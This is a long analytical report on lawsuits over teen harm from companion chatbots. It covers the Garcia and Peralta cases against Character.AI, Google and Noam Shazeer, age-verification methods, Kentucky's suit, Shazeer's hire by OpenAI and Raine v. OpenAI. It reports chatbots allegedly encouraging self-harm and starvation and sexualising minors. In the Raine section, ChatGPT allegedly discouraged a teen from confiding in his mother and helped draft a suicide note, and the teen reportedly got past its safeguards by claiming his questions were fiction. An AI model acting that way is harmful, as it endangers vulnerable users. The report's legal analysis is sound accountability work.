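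Conway inferred Google's knowledge of wrongdoing from its internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, which is the weakest inference in the order. The researchers' worry in 2021 that people would read too much into a chatbot's words does not show that they knew another company's app was defective two years later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the blog of Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, notes that a judge at this stage can't consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021. Conway did limit the unjust enrichment claim against Google, finding that access to models trained on Sewell's data was too indirect a benefit, though access to the data itself might qualify. Garcia had already dropped Alphabet from the suit at the hearing.

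The founders' motion bears most directly on Shazeer. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution gave the court direct power over him and De Freitas. She relied instead on the alter ego doctrine, which treats a company and its owners as one. In Florida, the doctrine applies only if the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that misuse injured the plaintiff. Owning and running a company does not by itself meet this test.

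Garcia's complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but Conway found allegations in it that "conceivably could support" the theory, including the claim that the two men had set up the company to get round Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving a shell behind. The founders did not dispute the theory in their sworn statements, and said they had not realised that Garcia was relying on it. Conway denied their motion for the time being, gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence on jurisdiction, and allowed the founders to refile afterwards.

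The founders had also argued that Garcia described no negligent act by either of them. Conway answered in a footnote that if the court had jurisdiction over them at all, it would be because the company's acts counted as theirs. She therefore did not need to assess Shazeer's own conduct, and the order does not do so. Critics can accurately say that a judge refused to dismiss him from the case, but she refused on procedural grounds.

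### The Peralta family's lawsuit

Three more families sued on 15 September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represented them, accused the company and its founders of knowingly designing predatory chatbots for children with Google's help. It also said the rating in Google's app store, which presented Character.AI as safe for children as young as 13, was fraudulent. That accusation concerns Google's own conduct in running the store and would not depend on who built the model.

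The best known of the three suits concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado. BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm* reports that she downloaded the app in August 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Her family alleges that she became addicted, withdrew from other people, lost sleep and struggled at school, and that the chatbots' messages escalated to graphic sexual abuse. She died by suicide in November 2023.

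Juliana had confided in a character about her friendships, and the character encouraged her to rely on it. The lawsuit alleges that she told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself and that it offered no help, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025). The article also reports that she and Sewell had written the same phrase about moving into another reality in their journals. The two never met, and may have got the phrase from the app or from something else they had both seen online.

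If the allegation about Juliana's warnings is true, it is stronger evidence about the company's safeguards than Sewell's last conversation, because her statements were explicit. The filters Shazeer described in April 2023 were meant to catch characters that encouraged self-harm. Such a filter checks what the character says, so it would pass a friendly reply that ignored a child's stated plan.

Shazeer was chief executive when Juliana died, and Sewell died sixteen weeks later. By the families' account, the failure in Sewell's case was not isolated. But Shazeer may have had no warning, since Juliana's family sued almost two years after she died and the company may not have known about her death when Sewell died.

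### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, six weeks after the new suits, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having "open-ended" chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). These are ordinary back-and-forth conversations (Engadget, *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*). The company immediately limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit until the ban took full effect.

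Minors could stay on the site, but they could no longer have long personal conversations with characters. The company encouraged them to use characters for creative projects such as videos and streams, and according to Hwb, they would keep access to a feature called Stories.

eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, gives the same starting date for the ban. Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, adds that it did nothing for families whose children had already come to harm. About 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users were under 18, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, which would be some two million people. If the company based that figure on the birth dates users had typed in, it missed the children who had lied.

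The company said it had received questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In its changes of December 2024, it had mostly tried to keep bad content out of the conversations. Now it was allowing that the conversations themselves might be the problem. This is close to the risk of growing dependency, which Thoppilan and colleagues had not measured in 2022. The company did not admit that the chats had hurt anyone, and it had other reasons to act. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating chatbots' effects on children, and the company was facing more lawsuits.

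Child-safety advocates praised the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Nolan later recalled that some of the families' lawyers had told Fortune they worried about the ban's speed, because suddenly losing a chatbot could harm young people who depended on it.

Later research gives that worry some support. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes users who felt that age restrictions took away something that had helped them cope, and who wanted time to adjust. Character.AI gave minors 27 days to adjust to its ban. The same study quotes a user who told a chatbot during role play that they were underage, after which it kept using sexual language. A ban on open-ended chat would prevent that exchange if the company knew the user's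 age.

### How the age checks worked

Character.AI checked ages in stages. Its own model first guessed a user's age, partly from the kinds of characters they chose to talk to, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a Verge report carried by the site techyes. Users the model judged to be adults had to do nothing more, and the rest went straight to the restricted version. Those who objected could send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, which asked for an identity document if the selfie was inconclusive. Character.AI said it never saw the documents, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported.

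A child whom the first model classifies as an adult never reaches the selfie or document check, so the system can be no better at finding minors than that model. On the day of the deadline, the checks seemed to be running only in the United States, and only for some accounts. Users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada said online that nothing had changed, and some American adults said they had never seen the checks. These are anecdotes, but they fit the Welsh government's guide, which said around that time that nobody verified users' ages.

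Chatbots can guess a user's age from conversation, but not reliably. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, run in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, including spelling mistakes, then asked each chatbot the user's age. The chatbots were right 93 to 99 per cent of the time when the messages stated an age or gave it away directly, for instance by naming a school grade. When the messages only hinted at age, through homework questions or favourite television shows, accuracy rose from 19 to 42 per cent as the hints accumulated.

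None of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although all the companies' policies barred children under 13 (Google made an exception for parent-supervised accounts). Some insisted that the user was not a child while answering in emojis and slang. The study did not test Character.AI and focused more on young children than on teenagers. But the results suggest that a company can easily catch children who say how old they are, as Garcia says Sewell did, if it chooses to act. Teenagers who don't mention their age are much harder to find, though Character.AI's model had the advantage of having a user's whole history on the site.

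Selfies are least reliable for the age groups that a ban on minors has to tell apart. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the available methods, rates the assurance from age estimation as low to medium and finds estimates least accurate for teenagers and young adults. In the worst case, software might place a typical 17-year-old above 20, or at 13 or 14. So a 17-year-old whom Character.AI's model had correctly flagged might pass as an adult with a selfie, while a young-looking adult might have to produce a document. Some people will refuse a face check, like one user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* who left a platform that asked for one because they feared exposing personal information.

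Evidence about Character.AI itself is thinner. Georgetown Law (2025) examined the platform along with Roblox and TikTok shortly before the ban, and described signals that such companies can already use to identify minors, including the age given at sign-up and age data in network traffic. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, calls the platform's enforcement weak and says that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Its evidence includes characters and chats that young people shared on TikTok, though some of those posts may predate the ban. None of these studies measured how many minors got past the new checks. State attorneys general were evidently not satisfied, since they told a court in October 2026 that any sale of the company must address age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

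In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have not worked for social media, that bans cut children off from useful tools, and that lawmakers should promote parental controls and narrower safeguards instead. The Texas case complicates this view because J.F.'s parents did use parental controls, and Character.AI got through because its age rating was too low. Parental controls also need honest information about age and risk. A ban that children can get around would probably still reduce the hours that many of them spend with companion characters, because some will not bother to evade it, but the most attached users have the strongest reason to try.

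### The settlements of January 2026

A filing in Garcia's Florida case on 7 January 2026 showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. All five families had the same lawyer, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, and he would not comment on the agreements.

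The four other cases match the Texas suit of December 2024 and the three suits of September 2025, so the Peralta family's suit was very probably among them. However, Levine discusses the Peralta case under the heading of litigation that continued after the settlements, which makes this slightly less certain.

The parties reached the agreements through mediation and kept the terms confidential. The public does not know whether anyone paid money, how much, or who paid, or whether the agreements required any change to the product. Shazeer was a party, but he may not have paid anything himself, because a company or an insurer often pays on behalf of its officers. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on young people's safety, and the company promised to expand its measures for teenagers.

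Conway dismissed Garcia's case after receiving notice of the settlement, Mealey's reported on 9 January in *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). The parties then had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, JURIST reported. That period ended in early April.

The parties in Garcia's case probably completed their settlement. Levine, writing in June, calls the first settlements "finalized" in one place but elsewhere says only that they still had to be finalized. He mentions no attempt to reopen Garcia's case, and such an attempt would probably have made news. There is even less evidence about the other four cases.

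A confidential settlement is poor evidence of fault. Some defendants settle because they expect to lose, and others expect to win but want to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Both motives were plausible here. A trial would have put a dead child's conversations in front of a jury, and it might have exposed internal documents from Google and Character.AI. A very large payment would suggest that the defendants feared losing, but the amount is secret. US evidence rules generally bar a party from using a settlement to prove that a claim was valid, partly because people would otherwise be afraid to settle. The settlement doesn't clear anyone either, and Shazeer left the case without any finding for or against him.

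At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that the app, rather than something else in her son's life, caused his death. Experts would have argued over his diagnosis, his months on the app and the messages he edited. She would also have needed evidence of what Google supplied beyond cloud computing, and of what Shazeer knew and decided while he ran Character.AI. The settlement ended her chance to get that evidence through the court. But it bound only those who signed it, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

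## Kentucky's lawsuit and Shazeer's personal responsibility, January to October 2026

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, on 8 January 2026, a day after the settlement notice in Garcia's case. It was the first lawsuit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The families' settlements didn't limit the state, because it hadn't signed them and was enforcing its own laws.

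### What Kentucky wants

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls the app defective and unreasonably dangerous, yet none of its five claims is for product liability. Two rely on the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The first accuses the defendants of misleading the public about how safe the app was for children, partly by omission. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the defendants allegedly left out that the app could assure children the characters were real. The second concerns the use of children's private conversations to train the company's model.

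The other claims rest on a new data-protection statute, older privacy laws and the state constitution, and unjust enrichment. The new statute took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before the lawsuit and seventeen months after the founders left, so the claim under it is very unlikely to apply to them.

Kentucky's case should be easier to prove than Garcia's in one important respect, because Coleman has to show that the defendants deceived or mistreated Kentucky consumers, while Garcia had to show that the app caused her son's death. Coleman uses the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta as evidence of the danger.

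He wants a permanent injunction, the profits from the alleged practices, and $2,000 for each wilful violation. By March 2025 people had opened more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, according to figures from Kentucky's complaint that Bot Mutiny reported. Kentucky has a little over 1 per cent of the US population, so its proportionate share of those minors' accounts would be about 28,000. At one wilful violation per account, the penalties would total $56 million, though a court might count violations quite differently.

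Coleman's lawyers also anticipated a defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users write. They argued, much as the Texas families did, that a character's replies come from the company's own model.

### What Kentucky alleges about each founder

Most of the complaint treats the company and its founders as a single group. It makes fewer allegations about the two men individually, and Coleman's lawyers make several of those on information and belief.

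| | Shazeer | De Freitas |
|---|---|---|
| What he knew | Google had held LaMDA back over safety; important safety work was unfinished when Character.AI opened; the app was likely to harm minors | The same, and that Google had refused to release Meena |
| What he decided or did | Helped incorporate the company and raised its money; wrote much of the model's code; controlled product safety, interface design and data collection; approved the release | Helped incorporate the company; wrote much of the model's code; supervised its deployment and directed staff |
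| What he said | Google was weighing risk against gain; the new company should launch as fast as it could; the app would help lonely and depressed people | No statement quoted |

The most important of these allegations is that Shazeer controlled product safety. The public version of the complaint gives no example of a safety measure he approved or refused.

His interviews are better evidence. In January 2023 he told the podcast *Aarthi and Sriram's Show* that the work was like alchemy, in which people try something and see what happens. He said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". He also predicted that the app would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". That prediction is the only statement by either founder in Kentucky's list of misleading claims about safety. A court may well treat it as a hopeful prediction,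 which generally does not count as deception in law. It is more damaging as evidence that he expected lonely or depressed people to use the app.

The list also includes a promise on the company's website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The lawyers cite a copy archived on 24 February 2024, four days before Sewell died. This promise is much more specific and was made while Shazeer was chief executive, but the lawyers don't identify who wrote or approved it.

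At least one allegation about what the founders knew conflicts with the dates. Coleman's lawyers write that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed in June 2022 that it was sentient, and that the founders left Google despite knowing of the concerns this raised. But the founders left in late 2021, before Lemoine made his claim. The dates allow a weaker charge, that the founders could have taken his claim into account before opening Character.AI to the public in September 2022.

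The lawyers also say Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". They put the phrase in quotation marks but cite no interview for it. In the interview they do cite, he said large companies had concerns about launching products that "can say anything". The paragraph about De Freitas ends by blaming the injuries on "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently a copying error.

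The LaMDA paper is stronger evidence, because both founders co-wrote it and it listed safety work still to be done. Kentucky treats that work as the minimum they should have completed before any release. The paper described the limits of a research method and did not make the work a condition of release. Still, it is hard to argue that the founders thought the safety problem was solved.

### The allegations unsealed in October

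Coleman blacked out parts of the January complaint because the company had given him documents under a confidentiality agreement. He filed the full text on 7 October 2026, and *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reported some of the newly visible allegations, none of which has been proved. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged suicide, and received an automated reply.

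The filing did not give every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that some were children. Horwitz noted that the circumstances of the chats were unclear. Kentucky dates the chats to 2025, after Shazeer had left. They would be evidence of his responsibility only if the faults came from the system he had built. By then, the company had introduced new filters and a separate model for minors.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Horwitz did not mention any ruling on Kentucky's claims or any court filing by the founders in response to them. The company filed for bankruptcy five days after the unsealing. This increases the founders' financial risk, because the state might try to collect from a wealthy founder what a bankrupt company can't pay.

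The founders will probably argue first, as they did in Florida, that the court has no jurisdiction over them. Shazeer renewed his motion on that ground in Garcia's case, and a footnote to her Senate testimony shows that she was still opposing it in September 2025. Conway's ruling only gave Garcia time to look for evidence that the company was the founders' alter ego, so the Tech Justice Law Project overstated it when it told supporters that the founders came under the Florida court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement in the product.

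Kentucky argues that Shazeer aimed the app at the whole American market and therefore at Kentucky. The company plainly did business there, since it registered with the state in August 2023 and sold subscriptions to residents. But the US Supreme Court has held that a court must assess each defendant's own contacts with a state, even when he was acting for his employer. Shazeer's fundraising and podcast interviews are fairly weak contacts with Kentucky.

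### Pennsylvania sues only the company

Pennsylvania brought a narrower case in May 2026. It accused Character Technologies of letting a character present itself as a licensed medical doctor and asked a state court to stop this unlicensed practice of medicine immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The company is the only respondent in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Notice to Defend* (2026), so neither Shazeer nor De Freitas is a defendant.

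The allegation undercuts Shazeer's argument for launching quickly. He had said that a chatbot friend could launch at once, while a chatbot doctor needed years of careful work. But users of the site could write almost any persona, so they could create a doctor as quickly as a friend.

### When a founder is personally liable

American law treats a company as a legal person separate from the people who own and run it. If an employee carelessly injures someone while working, the company is usually liable as well, because it is the employer. The chief executive also works for the company, so he or she isn't automatically liable for another employee's fault. Otherwise, anyone running a large firm would be personally liable for the mistakes of thousands of people.

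Officers are personally liable for wrongs they take part in or direct, even on the company's behalf. A manager who carelessly drives a company van into a pedestrian is liable, and so is one who orders a driver to take out a van with no brakes. Officers are usually not liable for merely failing to prevent harm, but some courts make an exception for an officer who was responsible for a particular matter, knew of a specific danger to others and did nothing.

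A court can also hold owners personally liable if they used their company as a front. Kentucky's test resembles the alter ego test that Conway applied in Florida, which requires both complete control of the company and misuse of it. Coleman's lawyers make this allegation in general terms. It seems unlikely to succeed because the company had roughly 130 employees and $150 million from outside investors, and kept operating for two years after the founders left.

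Consumer-protection law may give Kentucky an easier route. In cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, courts can issue an injunction against an individual who took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay, the commission must generally also show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or deliberately avoided finding out. Kentucky's courts don't have to follow this test, but Coleman's lawyers seem to have had it in mind, because they allege that Shazeer "had the authority to control" the practices.

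Under the federal test, a chief executive's title is good evidence of authority but not of knowledge. Authority alone could support an injunction, but an order about how to run Character.AI would have little effect on Shazeer, who no longer runs it. To obtain the penalties, which require wilful violations, Kentucky needs evidence of what Shazeer knew.

### Applying the test to Shazeer

Kentucky has to show both that something wrongful happened and that Shazeer was personally involved. In the public record up to August 2024, evidence of wrongdoing rarely coincides with evidence of his involvement.

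Shazeer almost certainly had a part in the release policy, because he described and defended it himself. Garcia told senators that Shazeer had bragged on podcasts that the platform was designed to "replace your mom". Together with his remark about lonely and depressed people, this suggests that he wanted users to form close attachments, although it sounds like a joke. Launching a product quickly is not unlawful, so the state would have to show that releasing this one, with the safeguards it had, was unfair or deceptive.

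Shazeer's responsibility for the weak age limits is harder to prove, although the wrong itself is clearer. The app stores rated the mobile app suitable for 12-year-olds from its release in May 2023 until July 2024, a month before he left, and the site accepted any date of birth a user typed in. Nobody has published a document showing who chose the rating or decided against checking ages. The company had only about 35 people in early 2023, so Shazeer, as chief executive, very probably knew how users signed up. A jury could reasonably infer that he also approved it.

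The filters help Shazeer somewhat because he described them in April 2023, which makes it hard to accept Kentucky's allegation that the defendants had no safety measures. His description also shows that he knew characters might encourage self-harm. The filters evidently failed to protect Sewell, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness. Kentucky would need evidence that a reasonable company could have done better with the tools available in 2023.

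Shazeer had general warnings. He knew of Google's objections and had co-written the LaMDA paper. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika, a competing companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of age checks. That was a public warning about this kind of product, although nothing in the record shows that Shazeer noticed it.

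There is no public evidence that Shazeer received a specific warning about a child. Coleman's lawyers cite a *60 Minutes* broadcast which reported that Juliana said 55 times in her chats that she intended to kill herself. Those messages passed through the company's computers in 2023, but no one has shown that an employee read them, let alone that Shazeer heard about them.

On this evidence, a judge could reasonably let the claims against Shazeer proceed if the court has jurisdiction over him, but a jury could also reasonably reject them.

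### The case for and against holding him responsible

People can hold Shazeer responsible even if he owes nobody money. He had the authority to delay the launch, restrict the app to adults or require a message directing suicidal users to a helpline. Character.AI announced such a message less than three months after he left, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Outsiders may infer earlier carelessness from that change, but a court generally wouldn't let Kentucky use it as proof, because the law tries not to discourage companies from fixing their products.

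Juliana and Sewell also died while he was in charge, and both had allegedly told chatbots that they wanted to die. Shazeer's policy was to let millions of users discover what the product was good for. He applied this policy to an app open to 12-year-olds, so children were always going to be among the users who discovered its harms.

Users wrote most of the characters, but this is only a limited defense of Shazeer because the model generated the replies and the company decided who could have an account. No court has found him at fault, but the settlements came before any trial, so we can infer very little from that.

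The best defence is that companion chatbots were new and had no agreed safety standards. In 2022 nobody had a proven way to measure whether a user was slowly becoming dependent on a character. This argument is much weaker for age limits and suicide. Other websites had long shown helpline numbers to people who searched for ways to kill themselves, and keeping children away from sexual material was an old problem.

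Shazeer's successors made the later decisions, including how to moderate the characters that Futurism found in the autumn of 2024 and how to handle the complaints of 2025. He shouldn't be blamed for those decisions by default, but the two deaths happened before he left.

On the public evidence, it is fair to hold Shazeer substantially responsible for opening an emotionally engaging product to teenagers without checking their ages. The evidence does not support the stronger charge that he knew the product was hurting particular children and continued anyway.

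Internal records could change either judgement. Kentucky alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including children under 13. If Shazeer saw such figures before August 2024, he knew that young children were using the app and roughly how many. Records would be more damaging if they showed that he had rejected an employee's proposal for age checks or a helpline message because it would slow growth, or that he had heard about a suicidal child and changed nothing. Records showing that he had asked for stronger safeguards, or that his staff had assured him the existing ones worked, would help him considerably. Coleman already has some of the company's confidential documents, but none of the unsealed examples that Horwitz reported shows what either founder knew.

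## OpenAI hires Shazeer and critics object, June 2026

On 17 June 2026, while Kentucky was still suing him, Noam Shazeer announced on X that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He called it a difficult decision and said he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built. *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that OpenAI told its staff the same day. Quartz (2026) reported that Google said it was grateful for his contributions.

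Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon welcomed Shazeer on X as "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" since the company began. Altman added that it had only taken ten years and would be worth the wait. Taken literally, the post dates his interest to before the transformer and well before Character.AI, so it is not evidence that he wanted Shazeer for his experience with companion chatbots.

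At Google, Shazeer was a vice president of engineering and co-led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says that Google brought him back in 2024 specifically to improve its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He also directed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for a new generation of Gemini. He had been back for less than two years, and Reuters could not immediately establish when he would leave (*Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026).

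### The job at OpenAI

Neither company gave the terms of the move, a start date or much detail about the work, according to The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. Most of what is publicly known about the job is second-hand. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) cites the data company Dealroom as saying that Shazeer would lead research on model architecture. 龙, drawing on press reports, gives a consistent account in which he would look for new architectures and develop the transformer further.

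A model's architecture is the plan of the calculations it performs on text. Training sets the numbers used in those calculations. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between words. Researchers who work on architecture often try to get the same quality with less computing.

Shazeer has done much of this work. In 2017 he was the lead author of a paper on "mixture of experts" layers, which divide part of a network into many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each word. This lets a model grow much larger without a matching rise in the computation needed for each reply. In 2019 he published a form of attention that lets a model keep far less information in memory while it writes. Versions of both ideas are now common in large models, which gives a lab good reason to want him.

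None of these descriptions gives Shazeer authority over consumer products or safety, and no known public statement by OpenAI, in June or since, does so. His work could still affect products. When OpenAI (2025) expanded Mark Chen's role as chief research officer in March 2025, it said Chen would "tightly integrate research and product development" and advance both capability and safety. That announcement came fifteen months before Shazeer's, so it describes how the company intended to work rather than his role there.

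Shazeer's research could affect companion chatbots fairly directly. Character.AI's early characters had very short memories, and a more efficient architecture is one way to lengthen a chatbot's memory. But architecture does not determine whether a 13-year-old can open an account or what happens when a user mentions suicide. As chief executive of Character.AI, Shazeer had the authority to decide such things, though nothing on record shows that he has it at OpenAI.

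### A contest for talent

Most outlets reported the hire as a win for OpenAI and a loss for Google. The Decoder called it and the researcher Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic the year's biggest stories about AI talent. The Next Web asked whether enormous payments can keep researchers, since Google had reportedly spent $2.7 billion to rehire Shazeer and then lost him to its closest competitor. It also treated the hire as a signal to investors.

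OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier that month, allowing a regulator to review its documents before the public saw them. A company that sells shares to the American public must eventually tell buyers about any lawsuits that could matter to its business. The listing was therefore a natural reason to mention the suits against OpenAI, but Quartz, eWeek and The Next Web all mentioned the listing and not the suits. They also left out the suits against Character.AI, though they described how Shazeer had founded the company.

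Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) listed Shazeer's move among several in about a week. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic two days after Shazeer's announcement. Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the transformer. Axios explained that, besides the knowledge in their papers, such people bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, and that other researchers follow them.

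According to Axios, top researchers choose a lab partly by whether they think its leaders will use their power responsibly. The article does not discuss whether labs judge researchers in a similar way. Its reporters evidently thought a new hire's past could be relevant, because they mention that another person who moved that week had left an earlier employer over "alleged misconduct", but they do not mention the lawsuits in Shazeer's past.

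The reports probably left out the lawsuits because they were short business and technology pieces, several of them published within a day or so, and the settlements were five months old. The omission doesn't show that the writers thought the lawsuits unimportant, but someone who read only the business coverage could learn what Google had paid for Shazeer without learning that families had sued him.

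龙 was an exception. A section on controversy near the end of its article mentions the Character.AI settlements and reports friction between Shazeer and some colleagues at Google DeepMind over things he had written online about transgender people and about staff who were concerned about Gaza. That friction was about his conduct towards colleagues and has no bearing on how he handled risks to children.

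### Futurism's objection

Futurism published the main criticism on 19 June. Harrison Dupré opened the article by noting that OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over consumer safety and wrongful death, and that it had just hired a founder of a company that had settled several of its own.

The article then covered Shazeer's career from his first departure from Google to his return in 2024. Harrison Dupré wrote that between those events, Character.AI had been careless about safety and moderation, and that Sewell Setzer had died while the founders were still in charge.

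Harrison Dupré linked the company's failures to Shazeer personally. She argued that a chaotic platform was unsurprising given the founders' attitudes, and quoted Shazeer's remark on *No Priors* about letting users decide what the product was good for. As examples of the chaos, the article cited Futurism's own investigations from late 2024, including its report on characters based on school shootings.

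Some of the school-shooting characters impersonated children killed at Sandy Hook and Uvalde, and together the mass-shooting characters had drawn millions of interactions. After Futurism reported on them, Character.AI emailed an account registered to a minor to encourage its owner to return to them, and kept recommending more. The emails are better evidence against the company than the characters are, because users wrote the characters but the company ran the system that promoted them to that account.

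They are weaker evidence against Shazeer because he had already left, and the article does not show that the recommendation system dated from his time at the company. His remark on the podcast also does not establish that he would have left those characters up.

The article then turned to OpenAI, whose chatbot, according to the lawsuits, had sent users into delusions and contributed to suicides, including those of minors. It quoted Altman's welcome and closed with Megan Garcia, who said that the founders should not keep building products for people, "especially children", and that the two men had shown they did not deserve the opportunity.

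Garcia was answering a question Futurism had asked her early in 2025 about the founders' return to Google. The article says so, but a reader who saw the quotation elsewhere could easily take it for a response to Shazeer's new job at OpenAI. Her reasoning still applies to that job, since she objected to the founders building products anywhere. Her objection also went further than the evidence about any one job, because Shazeer was working on Google's models at the time and was not running a service for children.

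The article combines the complaint that the industry keeps rewarding a man whose company allegedly contributed to children's deaths with the complaint that his arrival is a bad sign for ChatGPT users. Harrison Dupré makes the first fairly openly, remarking at the end that the AI industry still disagrees with Garcia, but leaves readers to infer the second. She never says what Shazeer will do at OpenAI or how he might make its products less safe.

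It also includes no comment from OpenAI or Shazeer, and no mention of a request for one. The other coverage of the hire has no comment from either of them on the lawsuits. Their silence is hard to interpret because lawyers commonly advise defendants not to discuss open cases. Shazeer still had one in Kentucky, and OpenAI had many of its own.

### A narrow debate

The criticism also reached readers through summaries that added no new witnesses or investigation. AInauten News, for example, published one with questions and answers about why the hire mattered, and listed Harrison Dupré's article as its only source.

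Public criticism of the hire in June 2026 came mainly from one journalist, who had investigated Character.AI for well over a year and quoted one bereaved mother. There was probably more argument on social media than journalists recorded. The published coverage includes no statement about the OpenAI job from a child-safety organisation, a lawyer for the families or an AI-safety researcher. It also includes no defence of Shazeer's record at Character.AI. The people who praised the hire praised his research and did not address the lawsuits.

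This doesn't make the objection wrong, since most of the facts behind it are well documented and Harrison Dupré knew the company better than most of the reporters who covered the move. But describing a broad revolt against the appointment would be misleading. The business press did not discuss whether the lawsuits mattered, and Futurism did not discuss whether it made a difference that Shazeer was hired to work on architecture.

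### Raine v. OpenAI

The objection had more force because OpenAI faced similar lawsuits itself, as Fortune (2026) had noted in January when reporting the Character.AI settlements. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, who had died by suicide that April.

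Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts, and his parents say it encouraged him to think positively at first. They allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. He told it about attempts he had survived. It sometimes urged him to get medical help, but it also discouraged him from talking to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, it advised him to keep the sign hidden. His parents say it later helped him draft a suicide note.

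The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They say OpenAI instructed it to assume users had good intentions, which weakened a safeguard meant to direct suicidal people to help. They also say that its warm, human-sounding language made users emotionally attached, and that OpenAI cut safety testing short under commercial pressure to release the model early. In an amended complaint that October, they accused the company of dropping a rule that required ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide.

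OpenAI had software that scored messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines' most serious allegation is that it repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and the company did nothing. No comparable claim about Sewell Setzer or Juliana Peralta has become public. The flags would not show that an employee read the messages, but they would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had no way to spot the danger.

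OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. The company said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI service and a website about suicide. It said he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and he had got around its safeguards by claiming his questions were about a fictional character. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

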